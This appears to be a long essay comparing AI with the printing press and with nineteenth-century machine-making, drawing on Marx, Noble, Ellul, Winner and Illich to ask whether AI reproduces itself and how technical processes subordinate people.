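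Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press did not by itself produce fixity. Readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could not assume that a book was what its title page claimed, because printers pirated, abridged and altered one another's work. Printers also corrected pages during a print run and, since paper was expensive, kept the uncorrected sheets. A single copy could therefore mix corrected and uncorrected pages, and Johns notes that no two copies of the 1623 First Folio of Shakespeare's plays were identical.

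Johns argues that people had to make print trustworthy. Booksellers built up reputations, the London trade kept a register of who owned which title, and readers learned whom to believe. Even Tycho set up a press and a paper mill on the island where he had his observatory. When such arrangements failed, printing alone did not make a book trustworthy. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star observations in a form he had not approved, and Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them.

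Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Much of Johns's evidence seems compatible with Eisenstein's case, since she was comparing printers with scribes, and somebody can find and list a mistake that appears in hundreds of copies. But her case requires readers to trust books enough to compare them, and Johns shows that building this trust took a lot of work by people outside the pressroom. They differ mainly over whether to treat that work as a detail or as the main cause.

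Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the century before. In the century after, they grew by about a fifth more than comparable cities, after he controlled for ports, universities, capitals and several other factors. Printers might have picked towns that were going to flourish anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, which affected whether a town got a press early but otherwise seems to have had no connection with its growth. The estimate then rose to 78%.

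The gap between 20% and 78% is uncomfortably large, and city population is only a rough indicator of prosperity. In a smaller sample with records going back to 1300, the advantage after 1500 came almost entirely from ports. That sample included only 16 ports with presses, and the estimate for inland cities was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dittmar suggests that printed handbooks of arithmetic and bookkeeping were most valuable to merchants who could move goods cheaply by water. Print probably mattered a good deal, as Eisenstein thought, but this evidence suggests that it mattered much more in some places than in others.

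The instrumental view does not fully explain Eisenstein's history. In the 1450s, printers in Mainz were producing indulgences, certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins. Sixty years later, printers spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences across Germany. The churchmen who ordered the certificates wanted cheap paperwork, and that aim does not explain how cheap copying later weakened their authority.

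Johns's history fits more easily with the idea that people controlled the press. But those people were a whole trade, with its own customs and disputes, and a single buyer could not ensure that a press produced trusted books. Someone who calls the press a mere tool would therefore have to say whose tool it was. Neither historian's argument depends on the press reproducing itself, and the press is a good example of a technology that had enormous effects without doing so.

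### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the most developed comparison between AI and print in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents in the making.

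Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, explains on his website that ideas pass from mind to mind through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He calls a technology "cultural" if it changes how this happens (Shalizi, 2025). Steam power changed people's culture too, but it is not a cultural technology in this sense.

The word "social" refers to coordination. A market price compresses vast detail about mines, wages and harvests into one number that a buyer can act on without knowing the rest. Such summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the detail from them, and they can mislead. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that watched a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and missed what was building up before the 2008 crash. They describe a large model as a lossy summary that people can rework by asking in ordinary language, made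 from an enormous body of human writing and pictures.

They also list what people contribute: the texts, the work of tens of thousands of people who rate a model's answers, and users' knowledge of what to ask. Someone who gets help with a letter of application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. On this account, the closure of a large model is low because much of what goes into it comes from people outside the process. Their history also fits well with Johns. Editors, peer review and libel law made print more reliable, and each came about because people worked for it.

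Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They trace the idea of AI rapidly turning itself into a superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, and suggest that if there was ever a "Singularity", a moment of runaway change, it began with the Industrial Revolution. This usefully corrects people who talk as if nothing like AI had ever happened, but it does not settle whether AI helps to build AI. That depends on what happens in laboratories, even if novelists had the idea first. The Industrial Revolution is also an odd precedent to cite against self-reproduction, since that was when machines began to make machines on a large scale.

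Farrell and Shalizi's argument about agency is stronger. They point out that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions but still look monstrous to the people they harm. If they are right, people could be subordinate to the system around a large model even if the model itself is not an agent.

### Who has the ideas

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao identify a limit to the comparison with print in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They observe that earlier automation mostly affected the secondary parts of intellectual work, such as communicating results. The press transformed how ideas spread, but people still had to have the ideas. AI can now produce pictures, proofs and theories in bulk, with much less human oversight.

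In their view, this separates the outward form of a piece of work from the thinking that used to produce it. Experienced mathematicians often judge a proof by what Klowden and Tao call its smell before they have checked every line, and a clumsy proof is usually easy to spot. AI-generated mathematics can look flawless and still contain a blunder such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. It can also be strange but entirely correct. The readers Johns describes had to worry about whether a printer had altered the author's text, while a reader of a generated proof has to wonder whether anybody ever understood it.

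Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the model is recombining what people made. Klowden and Tao partly concede this when they say that a generated landscape owes something to countless pictures of real ones. Producing new output makes large models a poor match for print, but it does not by itself exclude them from a class that includes markets, since no individual trader wrote down the market price either. AI's reliance on skilled prompting, one of the human inputs on the 2025 list, also looks less certain a year later, because Klowden and Tao note that software can now largely automate the prompts too. Klowden and Tao still regard AI as a natural development of human tools.

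*Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press*, an essay by a teacher of critical thinking, makes a similar distinction for the classroom. A book has an author whose assumptions a student can investigate, and its words stay the same, while a chatbot produces different text for each prompt. The point about authors seems right, but the essay takes for granted the stability of printed text, which Johns says people had to work to achieve.

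### Putting the analogy to the test

Comparisons between AI and the printing press are hard to assess because they rarely specify which feature of the press AI is supposed to share. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) proposes that anyone making such a comparison should state the human activity that the technology affects (the site), the principle by which it organises that activity (the governing logic), and the technical mechanism that carries out the principle.

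They apply this to finding information. A library catalogue and a language model both help people find information, but they work on different principles. A catalogue entry points to a source, while a model generates a likely answer from patterns across many sources. They call losing track of the source a structural consequence because it follows from the mechanism itself. A contingent consequence depends on choices people could have made differently. They count the press's identical copies as structural and the break-up of the Catholic Church as contingent, because the break-up also required translators and the protection of local princes.

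Qadri and colleagues treat the Church sensibly, but Johns's evidence counts against their other example, that the press produced "perfectly identical texts" and permanently did away with the errors of hand-copying. Printers mixed corrected and uncorrected sheets, so copies of the same edition could differ and contain errors. It would be safer to say that the mechanism made near-identical copies cheap, and that reliable ones depended on how people ran the trade. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest where they draw this line.

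*Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024) is a fairly typical example of the analogy between the printing press and AI. It describes the press as what we would now call open-source technology, which others could copy and improve, and reports that every major European city had a printing establishment within half a century. It argues that AI is spreading in the same way, so governments should oversee its effects instead of trying to control the technology itself.

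The claim about how printing equipment spread is historically wrong. By Dittmar's count, forty of Europe's hundred largest cities had no press in 1500. The method of casting type also stayed at least partly secret for most of a century. The comparison may suit models that their developers release for anyone to download, though only loosely, because copying a file takes no apprenticeship. It suits the largest models less well, since training one is extremely expensive and few organisations can do it. Overseeing effects may still be good policy, but this history is weak support for it.

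The method also doesn't prompt anyone to ask how a technology is made. Site, logic and mechanism describe what a technology does to knowledge when somebody uses it, and that description would be the same however the technology was produced. One can get round this by choosing the AI laboratory as the site, where the activity is building the next model. The press is then almost useless as a comparison, and a lathe would be more useful because it can make parts for other lathes.

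### Generating content and making AI

Unlike the press, AI can generate content and help make AI, and these discussions often mention the two differences together. Only the second involves self-reproduction, and a technology can have either ability without the other.

| | Does not help to make its own kind | Helps to make its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Does not generate content | A printing press | A lathe that cuts parts for lathes |
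| Generates content | An image model that illustrates a magazine | A model that writes code for training its successor |

The image model may put illustrators out of work and leave readers unsure what is real, but the pictures it makes for the magazine don't help build the next image model. In von Neumann's terms, it makes only D, the extra machine that a self-reproducing machine builds alongside a copy of itself.

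Generating content and making AI are easy to confuse because a computer program is a kind of text. After a printer produced a copy of Moxon's manual, a joiner still had to read it, find the timber and build the press. But when a model writes a program that trains another model, engineers can run it on computers they already have, and this completes much of the process of building the new model. Models can also write examples that engineers use as training material. In these cases generating content is one of the steps in making AI, though how much of the work models now do has to be measured.

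Whether AI forms a self-reproducing loop therefore depends on where its output goes. A million novels written by a model and only read by people create no loop, although Klowden and Tao's worry about work that nobody thought through applies to them in full. There is a loop if a few hundred lines of the model's code go into training the next model, even if no reader sees them. The output does not have to be language. A program that only lays out circuits for AI chips would also be part of a loop if manufacturers used its designs to build the machines that train later programs.

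## Machines that make machines

For most of history, craftsmen built machines with hand tools and little help from other machines. That changed in the first half of the nineteenth century, above all in Britain, and Karl Marx wrote about the change while it was still going on. The longest chapter of his *Capital Volume One*, published in 1867, is about machinery. It describes how manufacturers began using machines to make machines, and how workers who had once used tools came to look after machines. Marx explains these two developments separately, rather than treating the first as the cause of the second.

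### From the hand to the mechanism

Marx begins by asking how a machine differs from a tool. He rejects some writers' answer that a person drives a tool, while an animal, wind or water drives a machine. He objects that this would make an ox-drawn plough a machine. Claussen's circular loom, on which one worker wove 96,000 picks (passes of the crosswise thread) a minute, would be a mere tool until somebody connected it to a steam engine.

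Marx defines a machine as a mechanism that performs with its tools the operations a worker used to perform with similar ones. It makes no difference what drives the mechanism. When John Wyatt brought out his spinning machine in 1735, he described it as a machine "to spin without fingers" and did not mention that an ass would turn it.

Fully developed machinery has a motor, a transmission of shafts, gears and belts, and a working machine that acts on the material. Marx thought the Industrial Revolution started with the working machine. At a spinning wheel the foot supplies the power and the hand does the spinning, and inventors mechanised the hand's job first. This removed the limit set by a worker's two hands. German employers had tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once, but people who could spin two threads were "almost as scarce as two-headed men". The spinning jenny had 12 to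 18 spindles from the beginning. The steam engine had existed since the late seventeenth century without transforming industry, and the new working machines created the need for a better one.

The German word for the working machine can mislead modern readers. *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals* (1928), a later edition of the same volume, uses *Werkzeugmaschine*, which now means a machine tool such as a lathe. Marx mainly meant machines that spun and wove, and lathes appear later in his account.

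He then distinguishes a room full of similar machines from a system. A weaving shed may hold a hundred looms that share an engine, but each loom does the whole job of weaving. In a machine system, the material passes through a series of different machines, each supplying the next. Their numbers and speeds must therefore match, whereas a woman spinning at home could rest without causing a backlog. Suppose a carding engine, which combs raw cotton into loose strands, produces 60 kilograms an hour and each spinning frame takes in 5. The mill needs twelve frames. If the spinners slow their frames to 4 kilograms an hour, cotton piles up at 12 kilograms an hour until the manager slows the carding engine or finds three more frames.

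### How industry came to build its own machines

Craftsmen built the first factory machines. Marx points out that steam engines existed before there were workers whose only job was to make them. Inventors such as Watt and Arkwright could carry out their ideas because they found plenty of skilled mechanics already working in other trades.

This arrangement eventually held industry back. Handmade machines were expensive, and making them was close to an art, so the number of skilled makers could grow only gradually. Machines were also becoming too large, too regular and too complicated for handwork, and builders increasingly had to use iron instead of wood. In Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling's English translation, Marx gives the hydraulic press, the power loom and the carding engine as machines that the old workshops could never have supplied. The steam-driven iron presses that newspapers used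 by then would also be a good example, but Gutenberg's wooden press would not, since a joiner could build one.

Demand spread from one industry to the next. Mechanical spinning produced more yarn than hand weavers could use, which encouraged mechanical weaving, and both increased the demand for bleaching, printing and dyeing. All this trade needed better transport. Building railways and ocean steamers then meant forging, boring and shaping pieces of iron so large that only enormous machines could handle them. Industry had to "construct machines by machines", as Marx puts it, and became self-sufficient only when it did.

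Marx names two technical conditions for making machines with machines. One was a power source that was very strong and easy to control, which the steam engine already provided. The other was a way to make accurate planes, cylinders, cones and other shapes in metal. He credits the London engineer Henry Maudslay with solving this second problem by inventing the slide rest.

On an older lathe, the turner held the cutting tool by hand and steadied it on a bar while the work spun. A slide rest clamps the tool in a carriage, and a screw moves the carriage along a straight metal guide, so the straightness of the cut depends on the guide and hardly at all on the turner's grip. If gears connect the screw to the spinning work, the tool advances the same distance at every turn and cuts an even thread. A lathe geared this way can cut the lead screw for another lathe. French builders had made lathes with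 slide rests decades before Maudslay, but he deserves credit for making an accurate metal one part of an ordinary workshop lathe.

Steam engines helped make other steam engines. Marx notes that a steam engine drove the boring machine's immense drill, and that nobody could have made the cylinders of large steam engines without this machine.

There is a difficulty about accuracy here that resembles von Neumann's worry about each generation of machines being simpler than the last. A lathe with a slightly bent guide cuts slightly bent parts, so lathes built from those parts should be worse than their parent. British engineers got round this partly by hand. To make a flat iron plate without having one to copy, a fitter took three rough plates, rubbed them together in pairs, and scraped away the high spots until every pair matched. Two plates can match without being flat, if one bulges exactly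 as much as the other is hollow. Three cannot. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the amounts by which the plates bulge, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates match when their bulges cancel, so:

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0

The only solution is that all three are zero. The fitter also had to turn the plates as he worked, to catch any twist. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, made the method widely known in 1840. One good plate could then serve as the standard for the guides of many lathes. Machines spread the accuracy, but at this stage much of the improvement still came from people scraping metal by hand.

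### The toolmakers' trade

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained how improvements in machine tools spread. In the 1820s, hardly anyone in the United States specialised in making machine tools. Textile mills had workshops that built their own spinning and weaving machinery. Some of these workshops began selling machines to other mills, and later sold steam engines, locomotives and tools. Over the following decades, firms that made only machine tools split off.

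Specialized toolmaking firms could exist because industries with very different products used similar processes to shape metal. Manufacturers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal parts, and they all had trouble with friction, heat and worn cutting edges. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A toolmaker who solved a problem for a gun manufacturer could sell the solution to a sewing machine company that had the same problem.

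His best-known example dates from the American Civil War. The Providence Tool Company was making muskets and needed twist drills, which have spiral grooves, to bore a small part. Workers were filing the grooves by hand. Frederick Howe of that company took the problem to Joseph Brown of Brown & Sharpe, a nearby toolmaker, and Brown designed a milling machine that could cut a spiral. The machine could also cut gears and many other awkward shapes. Brown & Sharpe sold it to manufacturers in many trades, including some that made machine tools.

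Rosenberg's history fills a gap in Marx's by explaining how a gunmaker's problem could lead to a better bicycle. The slide rest made it possible to build good machines with machines, but for solutions to spread between industries, customers also had to describe their difficulties to toolmakers who remembered what they had done for other customers. The machine-tool trade as a whole probably had quite high closure for metal parts, since its members could make most of one another's equipment. People still came up with the designs, and many of the best ones began with a complaint from outside the trade.

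### The worker as attendant

While industry was taking over the making of machines, the factory worker's job was changing. Marx says that inventors first took the skilled operation from the spinner, who still turned the machine and now also had the task of "watching the machine with his eyes and correcting its mistakes with his hands". Then water or steam took over the turning, and the worker was left with only the watching and correcting.

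In the older workshops, managers divided the work into steps that suited human hands, though each worker then had to adapt to one of them. The designer of a machine system could split the process into physical and chemical stages without considering how a person would carry them out. He found a machine for each stage and gave people the remaining tasks. Marx concludes that the worker becomes "a mere appendage" to conditions of production that exist before he arrives.

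Marx compares the craftsman's tool with the factory machine in *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks of 1857–58 that he never published. A tool transmits the craftsman's activity to the material, and how well it works depends on his skill. In the factory, Marx writes, the worker transmits the machine's action to the material, supervises it and guards against interruptions. The skill is now in the machine, and the workers are "merely its conscious linkages". The science that makes the machine work is built into it, and the worker may know none of it.

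Marx's description of the factory is powerful but exaggerated. His own examples include fine spinning, where workers still had to help move the machinery, and nineteenth-century factories employed many skilled mechanics to set up and repair the machines that attendants watched. His language of giant limbs and demonic power also makes a factory sound as if it had purposes. The argument does not require this, because when an engine drives a row of machines at a steady speed, the people who serve them must keep up, whatever anybody intends.

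### What belongs to the machine and what to its owner

Marx objected to how employers used machines, not to the machines themselves. An MR Online essay on the chapter quotes his statement that the contradictions come from the "capitalist application" of machines. He argues that a machine in itself shortens the hours of labour and makes work lighter, but employers use it to lengthen those hours and make work more intense.

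Marx calculated that workers using machines could spin about 366 pounds of cotton in 150 hours of labour, while hand spinners would have needed 27,000 hours. The machines made this saving possible, but they did not determine whether workers went home earlier or the mill spun 180 times as much yarn. In his view, owners bought machines to increase the part of the day that workers spent producing profit, so they had no reason to shorten the working day.

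The same motive affects which machines owners buy. Suppose a machine takes 6,000 hours to build and saves 10,000 hours of work over its life, a net saving of 4,000 hours. Marx held that wages pay for only part of the time people work. If they pay for half, an owner who buys the machine saves wages worth 5,000 hours but pays a price worth 6,000, so he keeps his workers instead. Marx's example was an American stone-breaking machine that the English did not use because stone-breakers were so badly paid. Most economists now reject the theory of value behind this arithmetic, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because employers have less reason to buy a machine when wages are low.

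Using machines to build machines can bring machinery into trades where cheap labour had kept it out. If better machine tools cut the time needed to build a machine from 6,000 hours to 4,000, the machine becomes worth buying even at the same low wages.

Improvements in machine making can also put pressure on people who already work with machines, through what Marx called moral depreciation. According to MR Online, a machine can lose value without any physical wear, for example when manufacturers learn to make the same model more cheaply. Suppose a loom costs £125 (30,000 old pence) and wears out after 30,000 hours of use. If it runs ten hours a day for 300 days a year, it lasts ten years and costs a penny an hour. Now suppose machine builders improve so quickly that the loom will be worthless in five years. At ten hours a day it costs twopence an hour, but at twenty hours a day it costs a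 penny again. The owner therefore has a strong reason to introduce night work, which gets stronger as machines get better at making machines.

Self-reproduction and subordination are linked here, but the link depends on who owns the loom. The loom loses its value to its owner because he has competitors and must recover what he paid. If the weavers owned it together and sold to a protected market, they might keep an old loom and sleep more.

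The remedy therefore depends on the cause. If the harm comes from capitalist use, people can keep the machines and change who owns them. Marx takes this view in the *Fragment*, arguing that machinery would still be useful if it were no longer capital, just as gold would still be useful if it were no longer money. On his account, a machine makes the worker dependent only because he works for wages. Marx even thought that capital was unintentionally reducing human labour to a minimum and so preparing the conditions for workers' freedom. If the harm comes from the machinery itself, a new owner will not remove it, and somebody has to redesign the machines or stop using them.

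Marx does not separate the effects of machinery from the effects of its ownership as clearly as his remedy, a change of owner, requires. In a passage that MR Online quotes, he writes that the worker's "technical subordination" to the uniform motion of the machines creates the discipline of a barracks. But the machines would move just as uniformly if a workers' cooperative owned them. His collaborator Friedrich Engels accepted this openly in *On Authority* (1872), arguing that the machinery of a large factory would impose its authority on its workers under any form of society. After the Russian Revolution, Lenin urged Soviet industry to adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of timing and standardising work. A change of owner could therefore leave factory discipline much as it was.

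This kind of discipline is only part of subordination, which also requires that people cannot afford to leave. A machine system can set the pace its attendants must keep, but whether they can quit depends on whether they have savings, land or another job.

*Machinery and Modern Industry*, a University of Texas commentary on Marx's chapter, compares a washing machine in a commercial laundry with the same machine in a home, where the work is unpaid. The laundry's owner can wash more clothes with fewer workers, while the machine at home saves effort for the person who would otherwise scrub them. Factory workers sometimes attacked machines, but housewives campaigned to get them. However, advertisers also raised people's standards of cleanliness, so families washed more often, and some evidence suggests that total housework did not fall in many families. The commentary attributes this to the companies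 that sold machines and soap. Still, the case suggests that people may not keep the time a machine saves, even without an employer.

### Noble and the machinist's tape

Marx compares different ways of using a machine, but engineers also choose between different machines for the same job. The historian David Noble studied one such choice in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers looked for ways to automate machine tools, which until then had depended on a skilled machinist to read a drawing, set the speeds and guide the cut.

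Engineers at General Electric and elsewhere developed a method called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on tape. The machine could then replay the tape to make copies. In numerical control, the method that prevailed, a programmer worked from a drawing of the part, calculated the cutting tool's path as a series of numbers, and put them on punched tape. In principle, the machine could then cut a part that no machinist had ever made. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, had the original idea for numerical control. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it with money from the US Air Force and demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952.

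The tapes used in record-playback and numerical control both do the job of von Neumann's description. The important difference is who writes them. In record-playback, the machinist records the tape by making the part, whereas in numerical control someone in an office writes it and the machinist loads it and watches.

Noble argued that this difference helped decide the outcome. American unions had led a large wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946, and managers complained that machinists controlled the pace of work. Some of the engineers and managers he interviewed said plainly that numerical control would move decisions from the shop floor to management. He thought it also mattered that the Air Force wanted complicated parts and was not very concerned about cost, and that the MIT engineers preferred a system that worked from mathematics to one that copied a craftsman. The resulting system was too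 expensive and hard to program for many small shops.

If Noble is right, Marx's division between machinery and its capitalist use is too simple, because the owner's interests can affect a machine's design. A cooperative that took over a factory of numerically controlled machines would also inherit an arrangement that keeps programming away from the machinists. It could train them to program, but it would have to undo part of the design.

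Noble's critics argue, with good technical reasons, that numerical control won because it could do more than record-playback. The Air Force needed aircraft parts with complex curved surfaces, and a machinist who could not cut such a surface accurately by hand had nothing to record. A recording also preserves the machinist's small mistakes, and after a design change he may have to make the part again, while a programmer can change a few numbers. Noble replied that most metalworking is much simpler than making aircraft, and that industry neglected a cheaper method that would have suited this simpler work. That seems plausible for many shops, but it is hard to test because few firms ever gave record-playback a serious trial.

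Noble's evidence about motives also has a problem. A manager who says that a machine will give him control may be repeating a salesman's promise, and the promise often failed. Noble describes how programs contained errors, tools wore down and castings varied in hardness, so operators had to step in and adjust the speed. An operator who followed the tape exactly could ruin an expensive part, so managers still needed people who knew how to cut metal.

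Later evidence also counts against the idea that capitalist owners always take programming away from machinists. In *Computerised Machine Tools, Manpower Consequences and Skill Utilisation* (1983), Hartmann, Nicholas and colleagues compared British and West German firms that used machine tools with built-in computers. German firms were more likely to let shop-floor workers do the programming, while British firms tended to leave it to separate planning staff. Firms in both countries were privately owned and faced competition, but Germany had a stronger apprenticeship system. This supports Noble's broader point that people could choose how to organise the work, but it weakens the claim that the wish for control decided the outcome. His case is probably best read as showing that control was one motive among several, and that it mattered most where both methods could have done the job.

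### Pasquinelli and Doctorow

Engineers tried to put the skill of Noble's machinist on tape. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli bases a general theory on this kind of transfer in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a history of AI. His labour theory of automation holds that people first organise work among themselves, and that inventors then model machines on that organisation. He takes the idea partly from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of mathematical tables among a few mathematicians, a group of skilled calculators, and many people who only added and subtracted. Babbage set out to build an engine to do the adding and subtracting.

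Several of Marx's examples fit the theory. He describes a workshop where one person folded an envelope, another gummed it and others finished it, and then a machine that did every step and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour. The *Fragment* also says that capital absorbs the "general productive forces of the social brain". Pasquinelli extends this to AI, which he regards more as a model of people's collective knowledge and work than as an imitation of the brain. If he is right, many people besides the engineers have contributed to AI, and they may be entitled to some say in how companies use it.

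But the theory works better for some machines than for others. Marx himself says that machines moved away from their handmade models until their form depended only on the conditions they worked under. A sewing machine that uses two threads and a needle with its eye near the point does not sew as a seamstress does. Within AI, AlphaZero is a hard case for the theory because it learned chess without records of human games. Pasquinelli could reply that people invented chess and made the computers. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than that the machine follows the pattern of their work.

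Pasquinelli asks where a machine's design comes from. Cory Doctorow, who published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in 2026, is more interested in what happens to the person next to the machine. He calls a person who serves a machine a reverse centaur, and one of his examples is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the van track where the driver looks, and software reports lapses to the company. The driver is there because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. The driver is much like Marx's factory worker, who did whatever inventors had not yet mechanised.

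Doctorow also describes two ways a hospital might use software that looks for tumours on X-rays. It could keep all its radiologists and have them look again whenever the software's result differs from theirs. This would cost more than before, but they would probably miss fewer tumours. Or it could dismiss most of them and have the rest approve the software's findings at high speed and take the blame for its mistakes. Since the software could be identical in both cases, Doctorow attributes the difference to the employer, much as Marx attributed longer hours to the capitalist use of machinery.

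His remedy therefore focuses on employers and their workers' bargaining power. That seems right for the hospital, where managers could choose the first arrangement now if they were willing to pay for it. It is less complete for the van. A company could remove the cameras and allow more time for each delivery, but as long as the van cannot take parcels to the door, somebody must carry them.

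## How a process can subordinate the people in it

A company's software sets the pace for its van drivers, as the engine did for Marx's factory workers. In both cases, the workers are subordinate to the process only if they can't afford to quit.

A process can also change what people are trying to do, even if nobody hurries them. A school may set out to teach children to write, start preparing them for a test that includes no writing, and end up treating good test results as its purpose.

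In other cases people keep their own aims but cannot act on them separately. Suppose two grocers in a village both want to close on Sundays. Each stays open because a grocer who closed alone would lose customers to the other. If both closed, people would shop on Saturday and neither grocer would lose much.

The remedies differ. A slower schedule would help the driver but do nothing for the school. The grocers need an agreement or a law, because a grocer who closes alone will probably lose customers.

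### Ellul on technique

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a sweeping account of how people lose control. His subject was what he called technique. *The Technological System*, a chapter in a study of his work, explains that the word covers organisational practices as well as physical technologies. By this definition, filing systems and engines are both techniques.

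Ellul argued that technique augments itself, growing without anyone planning or choosing its growth as a whole. One of his examples was the internal combustion engine, which made both the car and the submarine possible. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner finds three conditions behind the argument: people everywhere are willing to seek and use new techniques, organised groups in every technical field work on them, and existing techniques are available to combine and modify. If all three hold, technique expands rapidly.

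Ellul thought that technique grew geometrically, by a constant ratio instead of a constant amount. There is some reason to expect acceleration, because techniques can be combined. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs somebody might try. But most of those pairs are useless, and the arithmetic doesn't show that the number of useful ones grows at the same rate.

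People do the inventing in this account, but Ellul thought it hardly mattered which people. He wrote that "literally anyone can do the job, provided he is trained to it". As evidence, he pointed to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who studied such cases, said the only question about the telephone was whether Bell or Gray would work it out in 1876, or someone else a year or two earlier or later. The fitters in the machine shop had power because the owner could not quickly replace them, so an inventor with a dozen capable rivals has much less.

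Winner defends Ellul but thinks he is wrong to treat science and technique as identical, to describe discovery as steady accumulation when historians find periods of turmoil and conflict, and to blur the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Ellul's argument also risks being circular, because a theory that describes only how techniques lead to other techniques excludes people from the start, and the conclusion that they don't matter follows from that exclusion.

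Ellul told his American readers that things would go as he described if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves. This condition makes him less of a fatalist than his reputation suggests, but he then needs to explain why people would fail to assert themselves.

### Winner on means and ends

A process may subordinate the people in it partly because they stop wanting anything the existing techniques cannot provide. Winner calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". On the usual view of tools, by contrast, a person starts with an end, picks a means, and judges the result by the original end.

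One of Winner's examples is the fashion for speed reading. Slow reading can give readers time to think, and Nietzsche advised them to take a walk and ponder what they had found in a book. A course that measures words per minute and comprehension leaves no room for this kind of reflection, and its students may come to think that the purpose of reading is to take in information quickly.

Another example is the American college entrance examination of the 1970s. A computer scored it, so it could measure only what a student could show by marking squares on a sheet during a four-hour session. Many students spent much of their last school year practising for it. Teachers told the testing organisation that if the exam did not require writing, schools would stop valuing writing and teachers would stop asking for it. Colleges had wanted a convenient way to compare applicants, but the exam also affected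 what schools taught.

Winner also quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told a government hearing in 1954 how his view on developing the hydrogen bomb had changed. He said the 1949 design was so awkward that one could argue against having the bomb at all, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Between those years, the method of making the bomb had changed much more than the case for wanting it.

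Reverse adaptation can happen to whole industries as well as to individuals. A large system of production needs reliable supplies and customers, so its managers try to control both. Winner takes three methods from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith: a firm can buy its suppliers, use its size to determine prices, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities. It can also influence its regulators, as American railways and oil companies did. Customers and voters then have less say over what the industry is for. *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay on Winner's book, quotes his proposal to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He wanted people to notice this kind of constraint even when they could not name a culprit.

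The word "autonomous" in Winner's title can mislead a modern reader. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out that current debates about autonomous vehicles concern who is responsible, whereas Winner was concerned with how technology reduces people's freedom. Winner sometimes wrote that a system "decides" to control its markets, but he explained that by a system he meant an aggregate that includes people who think and act. He also said that somebody is at the wheel, although the relationship between driver and car is not what the ordinary view of tools would lead us to expect.

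Reverse adaptation is hard to judge because new means often change people's ends for the better. Hardly anyone wanted to hear a dead singer before the gramophone, but it would be strange to call record collectors subordinate to it. A reasonable test for telling learning from corruption is whether people would approve of their new aim if they saw how they had come by it, and whether they could still give it up. Record collectors pass easily, while the teachers who warned about writing plainly did not approve of what was happening to their own lessons.

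### Illich's two thresholds

The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that a tool or institution can help people up to a certain size, but beyond that size it frustrates its original purpose and then harms society more widely. He wanted societies to set limits on growth before that happened. He called a society "convivial" if its members had the freest possible access to its tools, limited only by everyone else's equal access.

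Illich's main example was medicine. He placed its first threshold around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. He placed the second in the mid-1950s, when it became evident that medicine was creating new kinds of disease, including drug-resistant infections. Doctors' professional monopoly had also grown. It excluded the mothers and aunts who used to look after sick relatives, which created more demand for professional care than the profession could supply.

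Illich's second threshold is hard to accept as a judgement on medicine. The United States licensed the first polio vaccine in 1955, the year he gives for the threshold, and deaths from heart disease fell a great deal in later decades. He is more convincing about dependence. A treatment can work well and still leave patients unable to manage without the people who provide it, and whether that is worth accepting depends on how well the treatment works.

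Illich used the term radical monopoly for the dominance of one type of product rather than one brand. If Coca-Cola controlled the soft-drink market in Nicaragua by being the only maker with modern advertising, it would have an ordinary monopoly, and thirsty people could still drink water. Cars have a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, however many manufacturers compete to sell them, because they have shaped the city so that walking and cycling are practically ruled out.

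In a later essay, *Energy and Equity*, Illich estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The estimate is polemical, since people also enjoy where the car takes them and use it for errands that would be impossible on foot. But it shows why a person might not think a car is a good use of time. They might still own one because the shops have moved to the edge of town and the alternative is to walk four miles with the groceries.

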